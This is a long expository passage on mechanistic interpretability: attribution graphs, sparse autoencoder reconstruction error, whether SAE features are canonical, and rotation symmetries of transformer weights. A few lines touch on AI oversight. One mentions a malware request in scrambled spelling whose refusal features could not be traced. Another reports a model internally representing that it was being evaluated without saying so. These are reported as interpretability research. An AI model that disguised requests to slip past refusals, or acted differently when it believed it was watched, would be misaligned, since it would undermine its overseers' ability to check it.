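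Pruning matters because a short prompt can produce millions of edges. The default settings remove about 90 percent of the nodes. On one prompt about an acronym, a 236-node graph accounted for 87 percent of the input to the important nodes, a 55-node graph for 70 percent, and a 27-node graph for 58 percent. Ameisen and colleagues call this score completeness, but they compute it from the graph's own weights, without ablation, so it isn't comparable with the completeness score for circuits given earlier.

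### Dallas, Texas, Austin

The best-known graph shows how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, continues "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could have memorized the answer or first worked out that Dallas is in Texas. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the model's computation on this prompt with a cross-layer transcoder of 30 million features. In their graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while features for the word "capital" activate a group of "say a capital" features. Both groups then activate "say Austin" features. They concluded that the model does reason in two steps, but also uses a shortcut that skips the "Texas" step.

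They then tested the graph on the original model by setting groups of features to a negative multiple of their normal activation. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" unchanged. When they inhibited "say a capital", the model continued with something other than a capital.

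The most direct evidence came from swapping features. Lindsey and colleagues built a second graph for the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and found the matching "California" features. When they inhibited the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps with places that aren't US states also changed the answer, but some needed a stronger intervention, which may mean that those features fit the mechanism less naturally.

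The experiment supports a claim about hand-assembled groups of features under a strong intervention. The researchers fixed the groups before measuring any effects, and the intervention goes further than ablation by driving features below zero. Some of the measured effects on other features had to match the graph because the method holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's actual answer. The change to "Sacramento" is convincing by that standard, and Arora and colleagues later obtained a similar result with neurons.

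### Reconstruction error

Every dictionary misses part of what it describes. Bushnaq (2024) tried to measure the effect in a July post on *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*. Inserting one of the best SAEs of the time at a single layer usually made a model predict text about as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. A circuit that spans several layers needs several SAEs, which could make the loss worse. Bushnaq added that papers tend to hide the problem by reporting the loss on a linear scale, which makes a serious drop in quality look small. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that the conversion to compute is hard to get right and guessed that SAEs could still be useful tools.

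The 2025 transcoders still had large errors. By Ameisen and colleagues' normalized measure, the best one for Claude 3.5 Haiku left 21.7 percent of the MLP outputs unexplained, with an average of 235 features active per token. For a smaller 18-layer model, the figure was 11.5 percent, with 88 active features. When the researchers replaced the smaller model's MLP outputs with the transcoder's, without correcting the errors, the most likely next word matched the original model's on half of the test prompts. They had picked prompts that the original model answered correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence, so the match rate would probably be higher on easier text.

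In an attribution graph, error nodes represent the part of the model's computation that the features don't capture. They feed into other nodes but have no inputs. When a prompt requested malware using scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues could see that refusal features were active but couldn't trace what had activated them.

They reply that error nodes at least show how much of an explanation is missing, and that any description short enough to read will leave something out. They compared transcoders with neurons by setting weak neuron activations to zero, and found that transcoders gave a clearly better trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. However, they did not give the neurons the kind of trained correction that put neurons ahead on predictions in Shabalin and Piotrowski's test.

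### Features that are too narrow

A larger dictionary reduces the error but tends to split broad features into narrow ones. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found that no "say during" feature was active on all of them. The features also became more specific as the dictionary grew. An analyst could therefore conclude that the model has a single mechanism for the word when using a small dictionary, but many separate ones when using a large dictionary.

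Absorption leads to a different error. Ameisen and colleagues describe a feature for US cities that leaves out New York and Los Angeles, because the features for those two cities already represent that they are US cities. The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose that the model represents a text about New York with "US city" and "New York" at strength 1 each, in perpendicular directions. Two separate features would have activations that add up to 2. A single feature of unit length that points halfway between them produces the same vector with an activation of about 1.4, so the penalty is smaller. Someone who then ablates the "US city" feature will find no effect on New York and may wrongly conclude that the model doesn't treat New York as a US city.

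Researchers usually deal with splitting by grouping related features into a "supernode" and intervening on the whole group. For example, they might group a dozen features that all make the model more likely to say "during". This worked in the Texas example, but Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the grouping takes a lot of work and probably loses information. It also makes it hard to tell whether a mechanism generalizes, because different features in a group may be active on different prompts. Ameisen and colleagues suspect the underlying mistake is expecting one level of abstraction to suit every question. "Matryoshka" SAEs try to provide several levels at once by learning broad and narrow features in nested dictionaries.

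### A graph of a different model

A transcoder could reproduce an MLP block's outputs but compute them differently. An attribution graph describes the transcoder's computation, so it might be accurate about the replacement model and still be wrong about the original. The error terms in step 2 don't rule this out, since they guarantee only that the two models match on the unaltered prompt.

Ameisen and colleagues tested for this by making the same change in both models and comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects were similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (where 1 would mean the same direction). The differences then grew with each layer, and larger dictionaries matched the size of the effects less accurately. Shabalin and Piotrowski similarly found that transcoders respond quite differently from the real MLP block to small changes in the input.

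Defenders use the graph to generate hypotheses, which they then test in the original model. Individual edges are informative. When Ameisen and colleagues ablated a feature in the original model, the graph's influence scores predicted the effects on later features with a rank correlation of 0.72. Their case studies used coarser tests, in which they usually altered whole supernodes and reported the range of layers where the effect was largest. These tests are reasonable evidence for a route from "Texas" to "Austin", but much weaker evidence for the detailed connections in between.

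Holding attention weights fixed leaves a larger gap. Given a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly picks option B, 1945. Its graph traces the answer to a feature for text that follows "(b)" but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because the choice depends on where the attention heads attend. By searching further, the researchers found "correct answer" features that play a crucial role but that the graph had not led them to. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026), a forum post, describes an attempt to extend the method to attention by replacing GPT-2's attention computations, as well as its MLP blocks, with sparse features, using separate transcoders for queries and keys.

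### The programme at the end of 2026

Lindsey and colleagues estimated in 2025 that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published mainly the successes. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced a public library that let other researchers try the method themselves. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen list Gemma, Llama and Qwen models that the library supports, as well as an independent library from the research group EleutherAI.

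Google DeepMind and Anthropic have since moved away from trying to take whole models apart. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up ambitious reverse-engineering in favour of problems it could solve directly. Lindsey (2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December. The team had long aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components, but over the previous year it had shifted to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to new ways of describing model cognition at different levels of abstraction.

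Lindsey attributes much of the change to new needs. Recent models can do more reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output is becoming a less reliable way to monitor them, and the team now spends much of its time investigating why models have misbehaved. But Lindsey also acknowledges that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. The change is therefore evidence against the hope of explaining a model completely with sparse features, but much weaker evidence against directions or against using a dictionary to investigate a particular behaviour. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for June 2026 still included new work on SAEs.

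The "Jacobian lens", one of the newer tools, uses directions without a learned dictionary. It reads out the concepts a model represents at an intermediate layer. To do this, it averages gradients over many token positions to get one linear map per layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in the October *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that first sorts the activations into clusters and then mostly discards the clusters that give poor readings.

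The other tool works on the whole activation vector instead of dividing it into units. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe an activation vector in words and a second copy to rebuild the vector from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model internally represented that it was being evaluated but its output didn't mention it. Because each description applies to the whole vector, it can suggest what the model represents but not which direction, feature or neuron carries it.

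## The case that no unit is the right one

Some researchers doubt that any one unit is right. They think a model's activations can be decomposed in several ways that are about equally good, so a researcher should choose a unit for a particular purpose and shouldn't assume that the model itself works with it. Supporters of heads and neurons disagree with supporters of directions and features about which unit is right, but both sides tend to assume that one of them is.

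Most of the evidence concerns SAEs, because many people hoped that SAEs would find the model's true features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) made this hope precise by defining a canonical set of units as one that is unique (no other set would do as well), complete (it leaves no feature out) and atomic (none of its units divides into smaller ones). They tested completeness and atomicity by comparing dictionaries of different sizes.

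### Stitching dictionaries together

An SAE's output is a sum over its features, so a researcher can move one feature's term into another SAE. Leask and colleagues call this SAE stitching. They used eight SAEs for the same layer of GPT-2 small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, and added features from a larger SAE to a smaller one.

If the reconstruction improves, the added feature contains information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller SAE already had that information, so the reconstruction now includes it twice. For example, if an activation contains "red" at strength 1 and both SAEs have a feature for red, the combined SAE reconstructs it at strength 2.

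Testing every combination of features would take too long, so the researchers sorted them by direction. They called a feature novel if its cosine similarity with every direction in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7, because such features tended to improve the reconstruction. They swapped the remaining features for the most similar ones in the smaller dictionary.

By this rule, 657 features in the 1,536-entry dictionary were novel compared with the 768-entry one. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and its closest matches in the smaller dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE also did especially badly on inputs that contained the phrase. The researchers repeated this process in stages from 768 to 12,288 entries, and at each stage both the additions and the swaps improved the reconstruction on average. Smaller dictionaries therefore miss some information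 altogether, as well as describing some of it too coarsely.

### Splitting features with a second SAE

A larger dictionary may not be the remedy, because some features in the larger SAEs resembled several features in the smaller ones at once. Leask and colleagues explain this with coloured shapes. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can learn six features, one for each colour and each shape, and needs two of them to describe a blue square. A larger SAE can learn nine features, one for each combination, and needs only one. Training for sparsity favours the nine combinations, even though they add no information and leave "blue" without a feature of its own.

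To test whether real features are combinations of this kind, the researchers trained a meta-SAE, an SAE that rebuilds the directions in another SAE's dictionary instead of a model's activations. It had 2,304 entries and was trained to rebuild each of the 49,152 directions in a GPT-2 SAE from about four meta-SAE entries. A feature for Albert Einstein split into entries for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. A feature for the Android operating system split into entries for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

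They then gave a language model descriptions of the entries that made up a feature and asked it to pick that feature out of five. It chose correctly 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The four wrong options were random features, so the test shows that the entries are relevant to the feature but not that they fully account for it. The meta-SAE explained only 55.47 percent of the variance of the directions. The unexplained variance could include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists.

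Comparing the meta-SAE with an ordinary SAE of similar size gives better evidence. Many of the directions that the meta-SAE learned from a large dictionary closely matched directions that the ordinary SAE learned from the model's activations. Features in a large dictionary therefore often combine features that a smaller dictionary represents separately.

Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives canonical units, and they advise researchers to try several sizes and pick the one that suits the task. They studied only two language models and no very large SAEs, and they leave open whether some other method could find canonical units.

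### Different seeds, different features

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested uniqueness more directly. They trained SAEs of the same size on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They then paired the features of two SAEs one to one to maximize total similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared only if both pairings agreed and both similarities were at least 0.7.

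Two SAEs with 32,768 entries each, trained on an MLP block of Pythia 160M, shared 42 percent of their features, while two with 131,072 entries each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30 percent. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35 percent of the features in a given SAE appeared in none of the other eight.

Some of these one-off features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, yet the feature matched to it in another SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. So a feature that is easy to interpret may still not appear when another SAE is trained. Overlap between SAEs rose with longer training but fell with larger dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the SAE loss function, which has many local optima, and describe an SAE's features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation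 space.

SAEs can also reconstruct activations similarly well without learning the same features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs that had seen 5 million or 50 million tokens with a reference SAE that had seen 500 million. On Gemma 2 2B, their reconstructions were close to those of the reference SAE, but only 2 percent of features matched at 5 million tokens and 29 percent at 50 million. The paper also proves that features converge as the data grow, but the proof assumes that all the best solutions to the training problem contain the same features, and more data can't make that assumption true.

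The features that fail to reappear seem to matter less. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. A feature reappeared in about 75 percent of the other runs on average, but most features reappeared either nearly every time or almost never. The researchers removed some stable features and, separately, four times as many unstable ones, to compensate for unstable features being active less often. Removing the stable features did much more damage to the reconstruction and the model's predictions. Unstable features also tended to respond to surface details, such as fragments of words.

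Individual unstable features rarely reappeared, but together they covered much the same region of activation space in each run. Each SAE had apparently divided that region along different axes. This is more encouraging than pure noise, but the region had about 60 percent as many effective dimensions as the full space. A claim that information lies somewhere inside it is therefore far less specific than a claim about one feature.

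### SAEs with random directions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) checked whether the usual tests can show which of two dictionaries with different features is better. They trained ordinary SAEs alongside three restricted versions. One kept its decoder directions fixed at random values, another kept its encoder directions fixed, and a "soft-frozen" version kept each decoder direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

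The restricted SAEs scored close to the ordinary ones, at 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting a concept from a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. The editing test changes one fact about a subject, such as the country a city is in, and checks that other facts about it stay the same.

However, the soft-frozen version accounts for much of this success, and it is less random than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to some perpendicular direction. Two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's residual stream typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so a direction can learn a lot within this limit. The stricter versions did clearly worse on some tests. With fully random decoder directions, the explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58 in one comparison, and editing scores fell from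 above 0.7 to about 0.6.

Even so, 0.6 is a high score for random directions. The editing test selects a set of features to change, and a large enough random dictionary will contain some set that produces roughly the right change. A good score therefore doesn't show that the individual features are variables the model uses. Korznikov and colleagues present their result as a criticism of the tests rather than a judgment of SAEs.

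They also ran a simulation on activations they had built from 3,200 artificial features in 100 dimensions, so they knew the correct answer. When some features were much more frequent than others, all four types of SAE explained about 71 percent of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the true features. The result also weakens the argument against canonical units. The SAEs failed to find a correct decomposition that existed, so disagreement between SAEs trained on a language model can't by itself show that the model has no such decomposition.

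### Is consistency enough?

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) reply to the sceptics in a position paper, *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*. They argue that researchers can make SAEs much more consistent by choosing the right architecture and settings, and should report consistency routinely. Their measure, the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC), pairs the features of two dictionaries one to one and averages the similarity of the pairs. For dictionaries with $n$ entries and directions $a_i$ and $b_j$,

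$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{n} \max_{M} \sum_{(i,j) \in M} \frac{|a_i \cdot b_j|}{\lVert a_i \rVert\, \lVert b_j \rVert}$$

where $M$ ranges over all possible pairings. A score of 1 means that the dictionaries have the same directions, apart from their order and sign. On Pythia 160M, TopK SAEs scored about 0.80, after the researchers had selected the settings that gave the highest score.

This average similarity can't be compared directly with the 42 percent that Paulo and Belrose found in the same model, which is the share of features that passed a threshold of 0.7. If half the features matched perfectly and the other half had a similarity of 0.6, the average would be 0.80, but only half would pass. Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder directions to match, and used a different layer and a dictionary twice as large. The papers still disagree about TopK, which Song and colleagues found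 to be among the most consistent types and Paulo and Belrose found to be less consistent than ReLU. Careful tuning may explain part of the difference.

The high average also depends on common features. Average similarity ranged from 0.51 for the rarest group of features to 0.96 for the most frequent. A score of 0.80 would therefore be less reassuring to someone looking for a rare but dangerous behaviour than to someone studying ordinary grammar.

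Consistency alone would not make features canonical. Song and colleagues call it a prerequisite, with completeness and atomicity still to be established. An SAE could learn the same nine coloured shapes on every run and never learn a feature for "blue". Inconsistency also doesn't always mean that the features are wrong. When Song and colleagues gave SAEs 160 entries to represent 80 artificial features, the learned dictionaries scored 0.95 when matched against the true one but only 0.77 against each other. The SAEs had room for several good versions of the same feature, and different runs learned different ones.

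### Atomic features in October 2026

The best current case for canonical units comes from Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most $K$ features from a list of $M$, and that the features occur in every combination and at varying strengths. They then prove that any dictionary of the same size and sparsity that describes the activations exactly must contain the same features. An exact dictionary must allow at least $K$ active features per input, and one with fewer than $M$ entries would sometimes need at least $2K$.

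This partly answers the blue-square example. A "blue square" feature has a fixed direction, so it can represent blue and square in only one ratio. If their strengths vary independently, the combined feature can't represent every blue square by itself. But the theorem also requires combinations such as "red and blue", which never occur if each shape has one colour. A separate theorem relaxes this condition for broad features that are always active alongside a narrower one.

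Peng and colleagues also prove that dictionaries of increasing size should recover the most frequent features first and keep them, if the sparsity is set appropriately. They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70 percent of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 entries had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 entries. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 percent of their directions, while the overlap for principal component analysis, a standard way to find directions of high variance, never exceeded 15 percent.

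Some general features that split at intermediate SAE sizes also reappeared at larger ones. In the SAE with 512 entries, one feature responded to most words that begin with "a". In the one with 2,048, the closest feature missed most words that begin with "ab", "ap" or "as", and separate features covered them. In the one with 131,072, a general "a" feature reappeared alongside the narrower ones. The drop in coverage at intermediate sizes disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many active features per text as the largest, so overly strict sparsity may have caused it. Such sparsity could also have caused some of the combined features that Leask and colleagues found.

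These results are good evidence that larger dictionaries don't simply replace general features with narrower ones. However, Peng and colleagues haven't yet tested the theory on the residual stream of a language model that generates text. They also use the features of their largest SAE in place of the true features. Finding the same direction in many dictionaries also doesn't show that the model uses it in its computation.

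*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) uses "atomic" differently from Peng and colleagues, who treat atomic features as a fact about the model. Zhang and Wang want a dictionary whose features serve as the basic terms of an explanation, ideally with one feature per concept. It should cover every concept, contain no duplicates or unused features, give each feature one meaning, and need only a few features for any input. Whether a dictionary meets these conditions depends on how finely one divides the concepts, and so partly on the explanation someone wants. If "animal" is one concept, separate features for cats and dogs are duplicates, but if "cat" and "dog" are two concepts, a single "animal" feature mixes them.

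Zhang and Wang also evaluated hundreds of existing SAEs and found that the features with the largest share of the total activation were less interpretable and more redundant than the rest. In the median SAE, the ten most frequently active features supplied 7.8 percent of the activation on an input, and in some SAEs over 30 percent. An average over all features can therefore overstate the quality of the features that explanations use most.

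### Choosing a unit for a purpose

In their survey, Mueller and colleagues recommend choosing the unit according to the goal of the study, since types of unit differ in readability, level of detail and the amount of computation they require. A researcher might start with components to search a large model with little computation, or prefer a direction for monitoring a known concept. Mueller and colleagues also call for standard evaluations that compare different types of unit on the same task, and for new units that can capture nonlinear structure.

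A researcher's purpose can justify a choice of unit, but it can't show that the model's computation is organized around that unit. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) focus on this gap in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. Citing Leask and colleagues, they note that SAE features are not a unique decomposition of a model's activity and conclude that "as mechanisms, they are underdetermined". Several sets of features fit the same activations, so finding one set doesn't establish that the model's mechanism consists of those features.

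Hu and colleagues propose treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis and testing it against neighbouring levels. If a single neuron seems to represent something, for example, researchers should check whether the information is still present in the other neurons. In the prefrontal cortex, neuroscientists could still read task variables from the population after excluding the neurons individually selective for them. Hu and colleagues also recommend looking for whatever stays the same across random seeds and levels of description.

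Their argument is strongest against claims based on reconstruction alone, because interventions can distinguish between some rival descriptions. Suppose one researcher thinks a model represents "blue" separately, and another thinks it represents only combinations such as "blue square". If adding the "blue" direction makes the model describe a hexagon as blue, even though neither researcher's dictionary was trained on blue hexagons, that result follows from the first description but not from the second.

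### Are localization claims still true?

The coloured shapes also show what non-uniqueness does to a localization claim. Suppose that "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions, and that the model uses them to answer questions about colour and shape. A blue square has the activation (1, 1). Two researchers now ablate features, one with the six-entry dictionary and the other with the nine-entry dictionary:

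| Dictionary | Ablated feature | Remaining activation | Colour answer | Shape answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six entries | Blue | (0, 1) | Lost | Kept |
| Six entries | Square | (1, 0) | Kept | Lost |
| Nine entries | Blue square | (0, 0) | Lost | Lost |

The first researcher reports that colour depends on one feature and shape on another, while the second reports that both depend on a single feature. Both reports are true because each describes what happens to the model after a particular intervention. They would contradict each other only if the researchers left out which dictionary they used.

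Non-uniqueness therefore doesn't make a localization claim false, provided that the claim is about a stated dictionary. In "Colour depends on this feature and not on the others", "the others" has to mean the other features in the same dictionary. The second researcher would be wrong to conclude that the model can't represent colour separately from shape, since the first experiment shows that it can. A change of dictionary is most likely to overturn claims that something is absent or that the model stores it in only one feature.

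Some findings hardly depend on the dictionary. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced "Texas" features with "California" features, the model answered "Sacramento". That change to the activations has the same effect however one divides it into features, but their account of the steps in between does depend on the division.

Researchers can also make a claim less dependent on one dictionary by training several. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from many runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new SAE from the features that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE. A localization claim about one of its features still depends on dictionary size and training method, but much less on a single random seed.

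## Whether localization claims survive a change of basis

A sparse autoencoder's features depend on how researchers trained the autoencoder. The coordinates of the model's own activations are also partly arbitrary, because researchers can rewrite a transformer's weights to change every number in its residual stream without changing its output on any input. A localization claim that holds for the original model but fails for the rewritten copy therefore can't be a claim about the function the model computes.

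### Rotating the residual stream

The rewriting uses an orthogonal matrix $R$, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them. Its transpose undoes it, so $R^\top R = I$. Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026), in *ARO*, a paper on a new training method, list the changes that each weight matrix needs. In the notation used here, they are

$$W_{write} \to R\,W_{write}, \qquad W_{read} \to W_{read}\,R^\top$$

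The matrices that write to the residual stream are the embeddings, the output matrix $W_O$ of each attention head and the down projection of each MLP block. The matrices that read from it are the query, key and value matrices, the first matrices of each MLP block and the final matrix that produces the logits.

With these changes, the stream begins as $Rx$ instead of $x$. The first block that reads it computes

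$$(W_{read}\,R^\top)(R\,x) = W_{read}\,x$$

so its queries, keys, values and neuron activations are the same as before. It then writes $Rh$ where it used to write $h$, and the stream becomes $Rx + Rh = R(x + h)$. The same happens at every layer, and the last matrix cancels the rotation, which leaves the logits as they were. All the layers have to share one $R$, because each layer adds its output to what earlier layers wrote, and the sum would be wrong if the two were in different bases.

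Most recent models normalize with RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. A rotation doesn't change this quantity, so normalizing and then rotating gives the same result as rotating and then normalizing. But models usually then multiply each coordinate by a learned gain, and the order of this step and a rotation does matter, because gains stretch the vector along the original axes. For example, gains of 2 and 1 turn (1, 0) into (2, 0), but rotating (1, 0) by 45 degrees, applying the gains and rotating back gives (1.5, −0.5).

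One can fix this by multiplying the gains into the next reading matrix before rotating, which leaves a plain RMSNorm. LayerNorm, an older design, also subtracts the average of the coordinates. That step is linear, so one can likewise move it into the writing matrices. Han (2026), in *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes*, leaves the gains in place and therefore calls the symmetry approximate, with an error that depends on how much the gains differ.

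Gong and colleagues checked the result on an untrained transformer with about a million parameters. A shared rotation left its predictions essentially unchanged with RMSNorm and changed them very little with LayerNorm, but giving each matrix its own random rotation changed them significantly. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) rotated a trained model with 200 million parameters and one gain shared by all coordinates. The rotation changed the model's loss, which was about 3.02, by less than a different random seed would.

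### What a rotation does to an ablation

Suppose the residual stream has two coordinates, the activation is (2, 0), and a later part of the model reads it with the vector (3, 0). The result is 2 × 3 + 0 × 0 = 6, and all of it comes from coordinate 1. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees turns the activation into (1.41, 1.41) and the readout vector into (2.12, 2.12). The result is still 6, but each coordinate now contributes 3.

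| Ablation (set to zero) | Original model | Rotated model |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate 1 | 6 → 0 | 6 → 3 |
| Coordinate 2 | 6 → 6 | 6 → 3 |
| The direction that carries the value | 6 → 0 | 6 → 0 |

In the original model, the direction in the last row is (1, 0), and in the rotated model it is (0.71, 0.71). Ablating it removes the whole effect in both, because a dot product doesn't change when both vectors rotate:

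$$(R\,u) \cdot (R\,x) = u \cdot x$$

A researcher who kept using the direction (1, 0) in the rotated model would remove only half of the effect, so a claim about a direction survives only if the direction rotates along with the model. With more dimensions, each coordinate accounts for even less of the effect. A random rotation of a stream with 768 coordinates would spread an effect that came from one coordinate over all 768, with an average share of about 0.13 percent each.

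The claim "Coordinate 1 carries the value" is still true of the original weights, and anyone editing that copy of the model can rely on it. But it does not show that the computation is concentrated in one place, because a copy with identical behaviour spreads it evenly over two coordinates.

A stricter view would reject any explanation that changes when the behaviour doesn't. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) attributes such a view to Barbiero and colleagues. On this view, if two internal descriptions are transformations of each other and produce the same behaviour, any difference between the explanations comes from the interpreter's choice of representation. The paper objects that this doesn't specify how a violation makes existing methods fail in practice, and that researchers who insist on symmetries they find natural may overlook structure that affects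 behaviour. The objection is fair for the residual stream, since training could favour some axes even though the architecture doesn't.

### Heads, neurons and features

Localization claims about attention heads survive a rotation of the residual stream better than claims about residual coordinates. In the rotated model, a head attends to the same tokens and writes $Rh$ instead of $h$. Later layers in that model process $Rh$ just as the original layers process $h$, so ablating the head has exactly the same effect on the output. Reordering the heads in a layer changes only their index numbers.

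The coordinates inside a head are much less secure. A head's output depends on the value matrix $W_V$ and the output matrix $W_O$ only through their product, and for any invertible matrix $M$,

$$(W_O\,M^{-1})(M\,W_V) = W_O\,W_V$$

*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), a survey, lists this freedom to change basis separately for every head. A claim that dimension 17 of a head's value vector encodes gender could therefore be true of one copy of the model and false of an equivalent copy, while the claim that the head as a whole moves information about gender would hold for both. In many recent models several heads share a value matrix, and *GaugeQuant* (2026) points out that these heads must also share the change of basis.

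Queries and keys have a similar freedom in older models, because attention depends only on their dot product. Rotary position embeddings, which most recent models use, remove nearly all of it. They rotate each pair of dimensions by an angle that depends on the token's position, at a different rate for each pair, so a change of basis can't mix the pairs. According to *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026), only a rotation and a rescaling within each pair remain. By the paper's formulas, rotary embeddings reduce the number of free parameters from 524,288 to 1,024 in a layer with 32 heads of 128 dimensions and 8 shared sets of keys. A claim about one pair of query dimensions in such a model is therefore much better justified than a claim about one value dimension.

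MLP neurons have privileged axes because of the nonlinearity. Suppose that two neurons with a ReLU receive the inputs (1, −1). Their activations are (1, 0). If one rotates the inputs by 45 degrees, they become (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). No change to the next matrix can correct for this on every input. One can still rotate the axes after the nonlinearity, but this only redescribes the same neurons and doesn't produce a network of the same design with different neurons. The nonlinearity doesn't privilege the axes of the block's output in this way.

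Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, tested whether the neuron axes matter in an image classifier with 92 percent accuracy. They rotated the inputs to one layer's nonlinearity, froze that layer and retrained the later ones, then repeated this with the next layer. Retraining could not undo the rotations, and accuracy fell about as much as if the frozen layers had never been trained. But image models trained from different seeds did not learn the same neurons, so the axes matter within one network but are not the only ones that would work.

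One can still reorder neurons, and in some designs rescale them, without changing the block's output. With a ReLU, one can double a neuron's incoming weights and halve its outgoing ones. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) notes that in a gated block, one can rescale the "up" reading and leave the gate alone. Rescaling that reading by −1 swaps the neuron's two poles, so which pole counts as positive is a convention.

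So neither a neuron's index nor the raw size of its activation means much by itself. Neuron A may activate twice as strongly as neuron B in one model but not in an equivalent one. Attribution patching avoids this problem because a rescaling that doubles the change in an activation also halves its gradient, leaving their product unchanged. Rankings based on gradients alone are riskier. *Same Function, Different Gradients* shows that rescaling a head's queries and keys in opposite directions can change how heads rank by the size of their weight gradients.

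For an SAE feature, both the encoder and the decoder must follow the rotation:

$$W_{enc} \to W_{enc}\,R^\top, \qquad W_{dec} \to R\,W_{dec}, \qquad b_{dec} \to R\,b_{dec}$$

Every feature then has the same activation as before, and the error term keeps its length, so the SAE's training loss doesn't change. A new SAE trained on the rotated model might still learn different features, as SAEs trained from different seeds on a single model often do.

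| Unit | Changes that leave the model's function the same | Claims that survive | Claims that may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual coordinate | Any shared rotation of the stream | Claims about the stream as a whole | One coordinate carries a property |
| Named direction | The same rotation, applied to the direction too | How strongly it is present, and the effect of ablating it | How many coordinates it involves |
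| Whole attention head | Rotation of the stream, reordering of heads, invertible changes inside the value space | Where it attends, and the effect of ablating it | One value dimension has a particular role |
| MLP neuron | Rotation of the stream, reordering, some rescaling | Which inputs drive it, and the effect of ablating it | Its raw activation is larger than another neuron's |
| SAE feature | Rotation of the stream, applied to the encoder and decoder too | When it is active, and the effect of ablating it | A newly trained SAE would also contain it |

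The table gives only what the architecture guarantees. It leaves open whether training makes some axes of the residual stream more meaningful than others.

### Do trained models favour their own axes?

The early evidence came from outliers. Tim Dettmers found that a few residual coordinates in large transformers take values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah then saw the same in their model, where a typical layer had 20 to 60 such coordinates out of 1,280. If a model's features pointed in random directions, each would be spread thinly over all the coordinates, and extreme values would be rare.

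They measured this with kurtosis, which is high when a few entries of a vector are far larger than the rest. A vector of 100 entries with a single non-zero one has a kurtosis of about 98, while the coordinates of a random direction should have a kurtosis of about 3. The kurtosis of the model's activations was far above 3, and a random rotation brought it down almost exactly to 3. The axes therefore differ from random ones, but a coordinate could be large without representing anything of interest.

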